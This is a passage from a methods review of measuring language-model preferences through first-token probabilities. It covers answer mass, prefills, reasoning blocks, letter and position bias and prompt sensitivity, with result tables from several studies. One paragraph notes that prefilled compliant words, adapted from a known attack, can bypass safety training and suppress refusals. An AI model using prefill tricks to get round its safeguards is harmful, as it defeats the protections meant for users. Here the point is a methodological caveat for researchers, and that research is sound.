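| text-davinci-003 | Instruction-tuned | 0.98 |
| FLAN-T5 XXL | Instruction-tuned | 1.00 |

The two models with negative correlations were most accurate when the prompt contained only the question, and their answer mass was lowest with that prompt. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that this prompt is closest to the plain text that base models learn to continue. A lettered list also requires the model to match each letter to its option, and a weak base model may put nearly all its probability on letters without being able to match them. These models are long out of date, but researchers still measure preferences in base models, where the same problem could arise.

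Examples can also influence the answer directly, as the formatting example "Answer: C" did with Llama 2. Ansari guarded against this when he asked base models for random numbers. His two worked examples used ranges he did not test, 1 to 7 and 1 to 12. Their answers were 4 and 9, and neither was the base models' most common answer in any tested range.

### Starting the reply for the model

A prefill is text that the researcher places at the start of the model's turn, after the marker that opens it. The model continues from this text as if it had already written it. Cappelletti and colleagues' standard prefill was "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is: ". They recorded how often the most likely token in the whole vocabulary was one of the permitted letters. This measure is cruder than M but shows the same problem. SIQA, in the last two columns, is a set of questions about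 social situations.

| Model | MMLU, no prefill | MMLU, prefill | SIQA, no prefill | SIQA, prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5% | 99.3% | 69.6% | 99.9% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 85.9% | 97.0% | 90.9% | 99.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 0.0% | 56.4% | 0.0% | 98.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% | 99.2% | 0.0% | 95.3% |
| Zephyr-7B | 65.8% | 89.9% | 80.5% | 86.1% |
| Ministral-8B | 37.1% | 55.3% | 94.3% | 71.5% |
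| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 27.6% | 61.9% | 56.5% | 53.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.7% | 41.2% | 35.7% | 93.3% |

The Gemma models scored zero because they always opened with "The", as in "The correct answer is". The prefill helped in most cases, but on SIQA it made Ministral-8B less likely to begin with an answer letter, and Mistral-Nemo-12B slightly less likely.

The prefill also changed the ratios between the letters. Counting only the letters, average accuracy over the 14 collections rose by between 1.8 points for Ministral-8B and 25.9 points for Gemma-2-9B. A model that rarely had a letter as its top token did not always gain much. On MMLU without a prefill, a letter was the top token in under 11% of cases for both Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4, yet their letter ratios already gave accuracies of 63.1% and 76.4%, and the prefill added only 5.3 and 3.3 points. Gemma-2-9B's ratios gave 33.9% without the prefill,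 not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and 72.1% with it.

The improvement has exceptions, although Cappelletti and colleagues describe it as consistent across models and datasets. The largest is Gemma-7B on Moral Stories, a collection of everyday moral decisions, where accuracy fell from 77.5% to 64.3%. The answer probabilities generally became more reliable, which matters for anyone reporting them. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, the average gap between the probability given to an answer and how often such answers were right fell from 0.206 to 0.129.

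The wording of the prefill made little difference on factual questions. Across ten wordings, from "I choose: " to a sentence of more than twenty words, the standard deviation of MMLU accuracy was below one percentage point in every model. On Moral Stories it ranged from 2.8 to 9.0 points. Some models varied about as much on questions about how everyday events unfold, so moral content may not be the cause. Still, this much variation makes a single prefill a weak basis for measuring a preference. Phi-4 reportedly gained 5.8 points from other wordings on LogiQA, a set of logic questions, but this is probably a clerical error. For three collections, Phi-4's standard-prefill scores nearly match Zephyr's ten-wording averages, and vice versa, as if someone had swapped the two models' entries.

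In one case in Ansari's data, adding a prefill changed the model's preference but not the answer mass. Asked for a random integer from 1 to 30, Qwen3-1.7B gave 12 a probability of 0.807 without a prefill, and gave 15 a probability of 0.993 with the prefill "Answer: ". The answer mass was 1.000 both times, so neither result would have looked suspicious alone. In the same tests, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B appeared to favour 17 with and without the prefill, so the effect is not general even within one model family.

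### Models that reason before they answer

A model that opens its reply with a reasoning block puts almost no probability on an answer at the first position. The simplest solution is to switch the reasoning off. Ansari did this for the Qwen3 models by closing the reasoning block in the chat template, so the model continues as if it had finished reasoning. In Qwen3-0.6B, answer mass rose from about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ to 0.15 (the second figure is at temperature 0.7), and the larger Qwen3 models reached 1.000. Ansari warns that these results may not carry over to the models' default mode. If people normally use a model with its reasoning on, they rarely see the setting that was measured.

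Overlooking the reasoning setting can ruin a measurement. Guo and colleagues ran the confidence library lm-polygraph on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B with its default settings, which leave reasoning on. The library allowed so few tokens for an answer that all 500 answers from each model contained only the opening marker of a reasoning block and a line break. It still calculated a confidence score for each one.

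The alternative is to let the model reason and read the probabilities afterwards. If z is one possible piece of reasoning, the overall probability of A is an average over all of them, which a researcher can estimate from n samples:

$$P(A \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\,P(A \mid x, z) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(A \mid x, z_i)$$

This brings back the sampling noise that reading probabilities was supposed to remove. By the end of its reasoning, a model has usually settled on an answer, as the judges in the study of score distributions did. Suppose half the samples end with a probability of 0.99 on A and half with 0.01. With 20 samples, the standard error of the average probability is 0.110, compared with 0.112 from counting the final answers. Reading the probability after only one sample is worse, because it would give 0.99 or 0.01 and suggest a near-certain preference in a model that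 is evenly split.

A prefill doesn't replace reasoning. In Cappelletti and colleagues' tests, prefilled letter probabilities were about as accurate as freely written answers on most question sets. The clearest exceptions were MathQA and the harder part of ARC, a science exam, both of which have problems that models benefit from working through. If a preference depends on weighing several considerations, a model's immediate answer could likewise differ from the one it would give after reasoning.

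### A quoted question that took over the reply

The most detailed study of low answer mass is *Scoring the Wrong Question*, in which Guo and colleagues had models forecast whether a reader would get an exam question right. One model reads a passage and writes a note of at most 32 words. A reader who sees only the note then answers a multiple-choice question about the passage. A forecaster sees the note and the question, and estimates how many of 100 such readers would answer correctly, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. In simplified form, the forecaster's prompt looks like this:

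```
Note: [a short summary of the passage]
A reader who sees only this note will have to answer:
[question about the passage]
A: ...   B: ...   C: ...   D: ...
Answer with exactly one of: A, B, C, D.
How many of 100 such readers will be right?
Choose 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90.
```

The scored position is the start of the reply. The prompt contains two instructions, and the Qwen3 models followed them in order. On 64 questions with the same note each time, the five forecasts had a median total probability of 2.71 × 10⁻¹⁵ in Qwen3-4B, and a letter from A to D was the most likely token in 98% of cases. When left to write freely, in 63 of the 64 cases the model answered the reader's question and then gave its forecast on the next line. In a separate test with notes about an unrelated passage, a letter still came first in 58 of 60 cases, so the model wasn't just copying an answer from the note.

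To find the cause, Guo and colleagues deleted only the sentence that asks for a letter. Letters stopped being the most likely token in all four Qwen3 models they tested this way (4 to 32 billion parameters), and Qwen3-4B's median answer mass rose to nearly 1. When they kept that sentence and deleted the four options instead, a letter was still the most likely token in 67 to 89% of cases in the three smaller models. The instruction was therefore more responsible than the multiple-choice format in these models.

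Deleting the instruction changes the question, so Guo and colleagues also tried clearer wording. The table gives the median answer mass:

| Prompt | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Sentence added: the letter instruction is for the readers | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.009 | 6 × 10⁻¹² |
| Second sentence added: the model's task is to forecast | 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.002 |
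| Forecast instruction moved to a system message | 0.004 | 0.94 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Whole prompt rewritten from scratch | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Original prompt with a prefill | 0.9994 | 0.9995 | 1.000 |

The first added sentence spelled out whom the letter instruction was for, but it reduced the largest model's answer mass by a factor of more than a thousand. Putting the quoted question between BEGIN and END markers and asking the model not to answer it raised Qwen3-4B's median only to 0.004. The rewritten prompt worked for all three models. Another language model wrote it from a description of the task that did not mention the problem.

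The prefill "Out of 100 such readers, about " raised the median from below 0.5 to above it in all nine models tested with the original prompt, although falcon-7b reached only 0.53. In some of the other models, the cause was different, such as a chat template that left out a necessary space.

Higher mass is only useful if the forecasts also improve, and here there were real outcomes to compare them with. On 240 passages, each model wrote its own notes, answered the questions from them and forecast its own success. The forecast p was the expected rating over the five options, divided by 100. Guo and colleagues used two measures. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The Brier score is the average squared error,

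$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. A forecast of 0.9 contributes 0.01 if the reader is right and 0.81 if the reader is wrong. A forecast of 0.5 contributes 0.25 either way.

| | No prefill | Prefill |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, average of three Qwen3 models | 0.4929 | 0.6152 |
| AUC, Llama-3-8B | 0.5231 | 0.6044 |
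| Brier score, average of three Qwen3 models | 0.4749 | 0.2544 |
| Brier score, Llama-3-8B | 0.2640 | 0.2522 |

Without the prefill, the Qwen3 forecasts ranked the outcomes no better than chance. The prefill raised the average AUC by 0.12 (95% interval 0.04 to 0.20), although the interval for Qwen3-14B alone included zero. Even with the prefill, the forecasts ranked outcomes only modestly well, and their Brier score was still slightly worse than the 0.2500 from always forecasting 0.5 and clearly worse than the 0.2150 from always forecasting each model's actual success rate. AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so forecasts can rank outcomes usefully even when their values are poor.

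The prefill changed the renormalised preferences almost completely. Before the prefill, the forecasts mostly favoured 10, even though the readers answered about two thirds of the questions correctly. The favourite option was the same before and after the prefill on only 5 to 13% of passages, depending on the model. Researchers measuring preferences can make the same comparison because it doesn't require outcomes, and a change this large would show that at least one of the two readings is unsuitable.

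In the Qwen3 models, deleting the letter instruction raised the median probability mass above 0.9998, much as the prefill did, but the forecasts were worse, with an average AUC of 0.565 compared with 0.616 for the prefill in the same run. The single word "Number: " did practically as well here as the full prefill phrase.

The written answers were less informative than the probabilities, unlike in the 2024 comparisons. Averaged over the four models, the first forecast in the freely written reply had an AUC of 0.536, compared with 0.613 for the prefilled probabilities. Qwen3-14B wrote 70 for 232 of the 240 passages, so its written forecasts could barely rank them. The probabilities could separate cases that received the same written number, as they did for ties between judges' ratings.

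Preference prompts are vulnerable to the same failure, because a task quoted for the model to rate is itself an instruction. A model asked how much it would like to translate a sentence may well start translating it. When Guo and colleagues replaced the letter instruction with a request to translate the passage into French, six of seven models translated it in 22 to 97% of replies.

### Good scores at almost no mass

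The lm-polygraph results show why low mass alone is not enough to reject a reading. On TriviaQA, the models were usually about to write one of the prompt's labels, "(A) True" or "(B) False", where the library reads the word "True". Guo and colleagues therefore scored these labels too, with and without a prefill. The table gives the average AUC for three Qwen3 models with reasoning off, measuring how well each score separates their right answers from their wrong ones:

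| Score | AUC, MMLU | AUC, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "True", as in the library | 0.503 | 0.473 |
| The same, with the quoted instruction deleted | 0.587 | 0.731 |
| "True" against "False", renormalised | 0.660 | 0.860 |
| Label A against label B, same position | 0.563 | 0.857 |
| Label A against label B, after a prefill | 0.632 | 0.868 |

On TriviaQA, "True" and "False" together had a median probability of at most 5.1 × 10⁻⁸. Their ratio still did about as well as the ratio of the labels after the prefill "The possible answer is (", where the labels had a median combined probability of almost 1. The two scores differed by 0.008, which could be chance. Both beat all 14 of the library's own methods in the comparison, the best of which scored 0.815. On MMLU, the low-mass ratio did slightly better than the prefilled one, but that difference could also be chance.

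The library's own score still contains M as a factor, which can help or harm it. On MMLU, Qwen3-4B tended to have a lower M when its answer was right, so M tended to lower the score of right answers. On TriviaQA, the library's score for the same model had an AUC of 0.185, far worse than guessing. Llama-3-8B tended to have a higher M when its answer was right on MMLU, and the library's score did better than chance.

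It is unclear why renormalising worked for "True" and "False" but not for the forecasts. The explanation can't simply be that the model was about to answer another question, because that was usually true on MMLU too, where the ratio still reached 0.660. Low mass is therefore a warning that the model is doing something other than what the researcher asked. That is a reason to look more closely at the reply, but it doesn't show whether the ratio is informative.

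Guo and colleagues recommend six checks before using such a score:

1. Measure the answer mass at the scored position, in the complete prompt. They treat a median below 0.5 as a warning.
2. Look at the most likely token in the whole vocabulary.
3. Let the model continue freely from that position and read what it writes.
4. Make sure that the answers have different first tokens after this exact prompt.
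5. Look for a missing space or line break at the end of the prompt.
6. Try a prefill, repeat the other checks, and test the new score against whatever it should predict.

The third check takes little effort and is probably the most revealing. Seeing a reply that reads "A" and then "50" explains an answer mass of 10⁻¹⁵ better than a statistic would. The problem is also common enough to justify the effort. lm-polygraph uses this confidence score in 23 of its 30 ready-made configurations. In OpenCompass, a collection of tests for language models, 27 of the 131 configurations that use a model as judge quote a lettered question and then take the judge's first A or B as its verdict.

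### Whether a prefill measures a different situation

A prefilled reading measures what the model would choose if its reply began with the prefilled words, but in ordinary use the model writes its own first words and may rarely choose those. Ansari's minority argument therefore applies here too. If a model would write "Answer:" without the prefill in one reply out of a thousand, an answer mass of 0.99 after that prefill still describes only 0.1% of its replies. M doesn't reflect this because it is calculated after the prefill. A researcher with access to the logits can check how serious the problem is by multiplying the probabilities of the prefill's tokens.

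A prefill can also suppress refusals. Cappelletti and colleagues adapted their prefill from a known attack on chat models, and *On the Tip of the Tongue* notes that a few prefilled words of a compliant reply can be enough to bypass safety training. If a model would refuse to choose between two harmful tasks, the prefill "I choose: " is likely to make it produce a letter instead, and the data won't show that it would have refused.

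However, the model may have made its choice before the first word, in which case the prefill only brings it out sooner. Gilg and colleagues found some evidence for this. They had Gemma-3-27B choose between two tasks and recorded its internal activity at the token that ends the user's message. They then presented the tasks in the opposite order and pasted in the recorded activity. In a narrow range of the network's layers, this reversed the stated choice in more than half of cases. So at least a large part of the choice seems to be present before the reply starts, although the evidence comes from one model and Gilg and colleagues call it tentative.

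A preference can also show up where the assistant isn't speaking. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) had models predict a coin flip in the user's message, with a harmful task on one side of the coin and a harmless one on the other. The predictions leaned towards the harmless side. In all six comparisons with instruction-tuned models, a separate measure of the assistant's preferences, taken in its own turn, predicted which pairs of tasks produced the strongest lean.

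A neutral prefill contains no hint of the answer either. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, a generic opening did not help models recall facts they had failed to produce. Such an opening can still change a model's preferences, as it did when Qwen3-1.7B switched from 12 to 15. It is also uncertain whether models treat a prefill as their own words, a question that *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) examines.

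The objection is much weaker if the prefill is something the model would have written anyway. In the toy example where the model nearly always opens with "Sure" and then usually chooses B, the prefill "Sure" gives A a probability of 0.10, which is close to A's overall probability of 0.12. The first position gives 0.73. For the Gemma models that always begin with "The correct answer is", that phrase is a more natural prefill than "Answer:". Prefilling with the model's own opening works less well if the model has many different openings, particularly if some lead to a refusal.

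For any other prefill, the best test is to sample replies without it. Suppose the prefilled probability of A is 0.80, but only 62 of 100 freely written choices are A. The gap of 0.18 is more than three times the standard error of 0.05, so the prefilled figure would overstate how often the model chooses A in ordinary use, even if its answer mass is high.

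## Why high answer mass does not guarantee a preference

Suppose a prefill has raised the answer mass M to 0.99, with 0.97 on A (the poem) and 0.02 on B (the invoices). The researcher then swaps the two tasks, and the probabilities on A and B stay the same. The first result alone would suggest a strong preference for the poem, and the second an equally strong preference for the invoices. Together they show that the model favours the letter A, or whichever option comes first. They give no evidence of a preference between the tasks, even though M is 0.99 in both orders.

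When answer mass (M) is low, the model is putting probability on tokens the researcher does not count. A bias among the permitted answers moves probability from one to another without changing their sum, so researchers cannot detect it from M.

Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues, in *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, measured such a bias between options that gave no reason for a preference. Ten open models, the newest from 2025, completed short texts about a choice between options that were only letters, and the texts stated that every option was equally likely. The table gives the renormalised probability of A for five of the models, and the average probability outside the answer set in scenarios of this kind.

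| Model | Missing probability | A, two options | A, four options | A, six options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.052 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.009 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.060 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.011 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.017 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Even split | | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

Qwen3-30B had an average answer mass of about 0.99 but put 93% of the renormalised probability on A. If a researcher then assigned a poem to A and invoices to B, the measurement would favour the poem before the tasks had any effect.

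### Letter bias and position bias

A model has a letter bias if it favours a label such as A regardless of which option it labels. It has a position bias if it favours an option because of where it appears in the list. In most prompts A is also the first option, so both biases affect the same option.

Mondal and colleagues partly separated the effects of label and position by using words as labels and changing their order. The text again described both outcomes as equally likely. Llama-3.3-70B slightly favoured whichever outcome came first. Mistral-Small-24B did the same with "Heads" and "Tails", but it did not switch to "Right" when "Right" came before "Left". This model evidently favoured the label "Left" itself, so even labels that look neutral can affect the choice.

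### Swapping the order of the options

Suppose a model's utility for the poem is 1 higher than for the invoices, and whichever task comes first gains 2 in log-odds. The log-odds of choosing the poem are then 1 + 2 = 3 when it comes first and 1 − 2 = −1 when it comes second.

| | Log-odds of the poem | Choice probability of the poem |
|---|---|---|
| Poem first | 3 | 0.953 |
| Poem second | −1 | 0.269 |
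| Average of the two probabilities | | 0.611 |
| Average of the two log-odds | 1 | 0.731 |

Averaging the log-odds recovers the utility difference of 1, because the bias enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If Δθ is the utility difference and b is the bias, then

$$\ell_{\text{first}} = \Delta\theta + b, \qquad \ell_{\text{second}} = \Delta\theta - b$$

$$\Delta\theta = \frac{\ell_{\text{first}}+\ell_{\text{second}}}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{\ell_{\text{first}}-\ell_{\text{second}}}{2}$$

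The average probability of 0.611 is a valid prediction of how often the model would choose the poem if someone sampled its answers and put the tasks in random order. The 0.731 figure estimates how often the model would choose the poem without the bias. If the bias were 6 instead of 2, the average probability would fall to 0.503, which looks like indifference, but the average log-odds would still be 1.

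The calculation assumes that the bias is additive, meaning that it adds the same amount to the log-odds of whichever task comes first. If the poem gained 2 from coming first but the invoices gained only 1, the two log-odds would be 3 and 0. Their average of 1.5 would give the poem a probability of 0.82, which is too high. A researcher cannot detect this error from two readings, which are just enough to calculate one utility difference and one bias. With many pairs of tasks, a researcher can check whether the estimated bias is about the same for each pair. If it varies with the tasks, the estimated utilities may include part of it.

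Swapping the tasks while option A stays at the top removes letter bias and position bias together. To measure the two biases separately, the researcher also has to print option B above option A, which makes four versions of each pair. If both biases are additive, the average log-odds over the four versions is again the utility difference.

### How often the order decides the answer

In the example, the model's most likely answer is the poem in one order and the invoices in the other. This happens whenever the bias is larger than the utility difference. Park and Lee (2026, *One Bias Score, Two Factors*) studied how often this happens in 41 open models on 12 collections of multiple-choice questions. They asked every question once per rotation of its options, so that each option appeared once at every letter, and took the most probable letter as the answer.

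A common measure of bias is the standard deviation of the letters' shares of all answers, which is zero if the model chooses every letter equally often. Ok and colleagues prove that under these rotations it is exactly the product of two quantities:

$$\text{SD of letter shares} = \text{flip rate} \times \text{positional skew}$$

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes with the order of the options. The positional skew is the standard deviation of the letters' shares among the answers to only those questions. Multiplying the two gives the imbalance between letters exactly, because when the model chooses the same option in every order, it chooses each letter once and adds nothing to the imbalance.

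With two options, a model's choice flips when their order is swapped only if the model gives the same letter both times. Suppose one model flips on 80% of pairs and answers A in 60% of those. Another flips on 16% of pairs and always answers A in those. Both answer A 58% of the time overall, which looks like a mild bias. But the first model chooses the same option in both orders for only 20% of pairs, while the second does so for 84%. Researchers measuring preferences should report the flip rate, because models with the same overall share of A answers can have very different flip rates.

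Across all combinations of model and question collection, the flip rate had a rank correlation of −0.95 with accuracy. Within a combination, the questions that flipped tended to be those where the top two options had similar probabilities. The positional skew instead followed each model's overall bias toward particular letters. The questions all had correct answers, so this is indirect evidence about preferences. But a weak preference also gives two options similar probabilities, so a bias should overturn it just as easily.

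Ok and colleagues compared two remedies. PriDe, the letter-bias correction that *Look at the Text* also tested, estimates one bias per letter from 5% of the questions and divides it out of the rest. The reversal product is calculated by asking each question with its options in a given order and in reverse, then multiplying each option's two probabilities. This is the same as adding log-probabilities, so for two options it is the order-swap calculation. The table covers questions with at least three options. "Accuracy range" is how many percentage points accuracy moves when every correct answer is at one letter instead of another.

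| Method | Accuracy range | Pairs of models that change rank with the order | Change in accuracy | Change in questions always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 15.4% | | |
| PriDe | 9.6 | 15.4% | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Reversal product | 8.2 | 10.6% | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then reversal product | 5.3 | 10.6% | +2.9 | +6.6 |

The reversal product removed about a third of the flips and PriDe removed almost none. If each letter's bias were the same for every question, dividing it out would have made the answers agree in all orders. Estimation error may explain part of the failure, but the result suggests that the bias varies between questions. Swapping the order of every pair is safer than a general correction because it requires only that the bias be the same in both orders of a pair.

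With more than two options, reversing the order once does not cancel every letter bias. With four options, the reversal swaps A with D and B with C, so it cancels a bias that falls steadily from A to D. It does not cancel a bias towards both A and D, because an option that starts at one of those letters moves to the other. In the four-option data, the remaining bias was on average about half as large as the models' full letter bias. Rotating every option through every letter and averaging the log-probabilities would cancel any additive letter bias, but it requires one reading per option.

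The last column of the table shows that answers can become more stable without becoming correct. The reversal product raised the share of questions that were consistently wrong by more than it raised accuracy, because many answers settled on a wrong option that the model already favoured. A preference that survives reordering may still depend on something else in the prompt.

### Favourite numbers

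Models are also biased toward certain digits, which affects ratings. Huang and Liu studied this bias by having models choose a number from 1 to 30, a task where all answers are equally valid. After renormalising, Qwen3-4B gave 17 a probability of 0.79, and a later variant of the same model gave it 0.82. Qwen3-8B gave 15 a probability of 0.53 and 17 a probability of 0.47. These figures resemble strong preferences, and Ansari found similar ones with an answer mass close to 1, but a model has no obvious reason to prefer 17.

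How strongly the model favoured one number depended heavily on wording. Across 18 ways of asking Qwen3-4B for a number in this range, the odds between 15 and 17 ran from about 1.5 to 1 up to more than 8 billion to 1. The favourite was 23 under one wording and 15 under another.

Huang and Liu also changed the models' favourite number by setting the activation of a single neuron to zero, a different one in each model. When they asked for a number from 1 to 40 in new wordings, the share of sampled replies that were 17 rose from 0.02 to 0.77 in Qwen3-4B and from 0.15 to 0.95 in Qwen3-8B. Switching off any one of 100 random neurons with similarly large output weights raised the probability of 17 by at most 0.003. They had chosen each neuron partly for its effect on this same range, so only the wordings in the test were new. The experiment does not explain where the models' natural favourites come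 from.

A gentler edit shows why the top answer alone is a poor measure of change. Slightly raising one neuron's activation lowered the log-odds of 17 over 15 in all 18 wordings, by 0.28 on average, but changed the top answer in only one. The two numbers were already close in that wording, where 17 fell from 0.60 to 0.49 and 15 rose from 0.40 to 0.51. The same edit raised the log-odds of 17 over 23 by 0.40 even though 17 became less likely, so a gain against one rival doesn't mean that an answer has become more likely overall.

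On a rating scale, a bias towards one digit can distort the expected rating R even when the model answers every time. Suppose that without any bias a model would give the digits 1 to 5 probabilities of 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50, so that R is 4.15. If a bias towards 3 raises that digit's logit by 1.5, R falls to 3.85. Reversing the scale, so that 1 means "very much", does not help here, because 3 stays in the middle and the converted rating is again 3.85. The same bias would also pull the ratings of other tasks towards 3 and usually make them look more alike than they are. Replacing the digits with letters would remove this bias, but it could introduce a letter bias and, as the depression study found, change the results in other ways.

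### Changes that should not matter

Mohammadi's study of simulated choices tests whether a preference stays the same after small changes to the prompt. Four open models chose between two flights, two hotels or two phones, with 16 questions for each product. On the 48 original prompts, the median answer mass was 0.937 for Muse Glimmer and above 0.999 for the other three models. Gemma 4 12B had an answer mass of 0.054 on one prompt, so a high median does not guarantee a high mass on every question.

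In one question, option A is a five-hour flight for $200 and option B is a two-hour flight for $350. Muse Glimmer gave the cheaper flight a probability of 0.438. Adding four invisible zero-width spaces raised this to 0.531, which reversed the choice. Adding a fifth brought it to exactly 0.500. For Gemma 4 12B, five blank lines lowered the probability of the cheaper flight from 0.915 to 0.593. Mohammadi picked these two cases because they show the problem clearly, but shifts from single changes like these were not rare. In three of the four models, adding blank lines changed the log-odds on all 16 flight questions.

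Probabilities near zero or one can hide such changes. Gemma 4 31B assigned the cheaper flight a probability of at most 0.001 regardless of how many blank lines the prompt contained, but the log-odds varied by up to 5.19. This matters when fitting Bradley–Terry utilities to log-odds.

Mohammadi compared the effect of wording with that of a substantial change by combining ten small edits, such as replacing "Flight" with "Option" or a comma with a semicolon, with a $150 change in the price of flight A. He ran every combination and credited each change with its Shapley value, which is its average effect on the log-odds over all the orders in which the changes could be made. For Qwen 3.8 27B and Muse Glimmer, the ten edits together received more credit than the price change on half of the flight questions. For the two Gemma models, the price change received more credit on three quarters of the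 flight questions.

The wording also changed how a model responded to the price. On the question above, making flight A $150 more expensive lowered Muse Glimmer's log-odds of choosing it by 3.25 with the original wording and by 2.50 after all ten edits. Writing "costs only $200" raised the probability of the cheaper flight under the original wording. But across all 1,024 combinations of the ten edits, "only" raised it in 347 cases, lowered it in 429 and made no difference in 248, so an experimenter using one prompt could have reported an effect in either direction.

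When Mohammadi divided the credit for Muse Glimmer's answer among all 49 pieces of the prompt, the two prices and two travel times received only 11.2%. This share is low partly because the prompt was split into so many pieces. If all 49 counted equally, these four would receive 8.2%. In Qwen 3.8 27B, treating the rest of the prompt as one piece raised the median share of the prices and times from 19.1% to 64.7%.

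The best evidence that the models respond to the flights comes from ten questions in which one flight was better on price or time and no worse on the other. All four models chose the better flight every time, with a probability above 0.9. The better flight was A in five questions and B in the other five, so a letter bias cannot explain the result. The models have consistent preferences when the difference between the options is large. Layout and wording have the most influence on close decisions, which are often the ones a researcher wants to learn about.

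### When another way of asking gives another answer

In the 2024 comparisons by Wang and colleagues, first-token probabilities often disagreed with written answers because the model was about to write something else. Mondal and colleagues found disagreements even when the answer options held nearly all the probability. They gave ten models roughly 1,300 problems about chance in two forms, as multiple-choice questions and as texts that stop just before the outcome.

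One problem gives the rates of burnout, anxiety and depression among hospital staff inside and outside surgical wards. Based on these rates, a staff member called Sam has about a 15% chance of burnout and an 11% chance of anxiety. When a multiple-choice question asked how likely Sam was to suffer from anxiety, Llama-3.3-70B assigned 99.96% probability to the correct answer, 11%. But when asked to complete a sentence naming the condition Sam was most likely to have, it assigned 99.08% to "anxiety", even though burnout was more likely. In problems of this kind, the model assigned an average of 0.3% probability outside the answer set.

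The model then wrote a justification in which it correctly calculated 14.56% for burnout and 10.54% for anxiety, but still concluded that anxiety was the most likely. Text written after an answer is therefore weak confirmation of it, because the model may justify whatever token it has already produced. A written answer is better evidence if the model could reason before giving it.

Most of the ten models gave good multiple-choice answers but poor completions on these medical problems. Irrelevant history also affected the completions. Llama-3.3-70B spread its probability almost evenly over the faces of a fair die, but much less evenly when the text mentioned an earlier, independent roll. In the dice problems, every model put at least 98% of its probability on the possible answers on average.

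These results show that an answer mass near 1 and a near-certain choice can coexist with evidence against that choice from the same model, given the same facts. They do not show that written answers are more reliable than probabilities, because Mondal and colleagues scored the multiple-choice answers by their token probabilities too, and one form of the medical problem requires a percentage while the other requires a diagnosis.

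The reply format also affects preferences between tasks. In one experiment, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 compared 12 tasks in pairs. Ten were the five most preferred and five least preferred tasks from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4, and the other two were "Do nothing" and "Do anything you like". Each comparison used five question templates. The models replied either in free text, from which another model identified the choice, or in a structured format that allowed only the two options. The experimenter fitted Bradley–Terry ratings, with "Do nothing" set to zero.

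Every task's rating had the same sign in both models and both formats, so the models agreed on which tasks were better or worse than doing nothing. The sizes of the ratings differed considerably between formats, in some cases by more than the statistical uncertainty. One reason is that both models often refused to choose between two harmful tasks in free text, while the structured format forced a choice, as a mask would. Being able to reason in free text may also have affected the ratings. Using five templates makes a rating less dependent on any one of them, but averaging over them hides how much the results vary between templates.

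The models also chose between sequences of two tasks, but only in the structured format. A sequence's rating rose with the sum of its two tasks' ratings, as it would if preferences were fairly stable, but the match was far from perfect. Haiku rated doing nothing below many single tasks but above sequences of those tasks.

### What a preference claim needs besides answer mass

To claim that a model prefers the poem to the invoices, a researcher needs results that a bias towards a letter, position or phrase cannot explain on its own.

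| Check | How to run it | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering | Swap the options and average the log-odds | The preference is weaker than the bias |
| Relabelling | Use other labels, or print B above A | The model favours a label |
| Rewording | Try several equivalent wordings and layouts | The result belongs partly to one prompt |
| Text answers | Sample replies that leave room for reasoning | The reading describes only the scored position |

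The first three checks take little compute when the logits are available. Two orders, two sets of labels and five wordings make 20 readings per pair. For all 190 pairs of 20 tasks, that is 3,800 model runs, and none has to generate text.

The log-odds must keep the same sign across the versions to show which option the model prefers, and must stay close together to show how strong the preference is. If the log-odds for the poem range from 0.5 to 3, the model favours the poem in every version, but the probability that it chooses the poem ranges from 0.62 to 0.95. Reporting only the average would make the estimate look more precise than it is. If the sign changes, the model may be close to indifferent, or it may have a real preference that is smaller than its biases. Averaging over the option orders can sometimes recover such a preference if the bias is additive.

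A pair of identical options is a useful control. Because the options have the same utility, the log-odds between them measure the combined bias of letter and position in that prompt. Mohammadi's design includes four such questions for each product. If the log-odds for identical options are 2, then log-odds of 1.5 for two different options, shown in only one order, are no evidence of a preference.

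Text answers, like probabilities, need to be tested with the options in both orders. Blumer and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to pick the first of two baby names in its sampled replies. If a researcher presents the options in only one order, text and probabilities can agree perfectly because they share the same bias.

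## Probability-mass thresholds in published studies

Some researchers exclude a response from the analysis when its answer mass M is too low. Their cutoffs, called mass thresholds, range from 0.0001 to 0.90 because they are meant to prevent different problems and often apply to different quantities.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) used language models to judge whether fine-tuning had made other models misaligned. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) tested whether a suggested value changes a model's choice in economic games.

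| Study | Cutoff | Quantity | Unit excluded | Stated reason | Fixed in advance | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ansari | 0.0001 | Complete integers, with stop factor | One result row | A ratio of near-zero numbers is meaningless | Yes | 1,247 of 12,325 rows (10.1%) |
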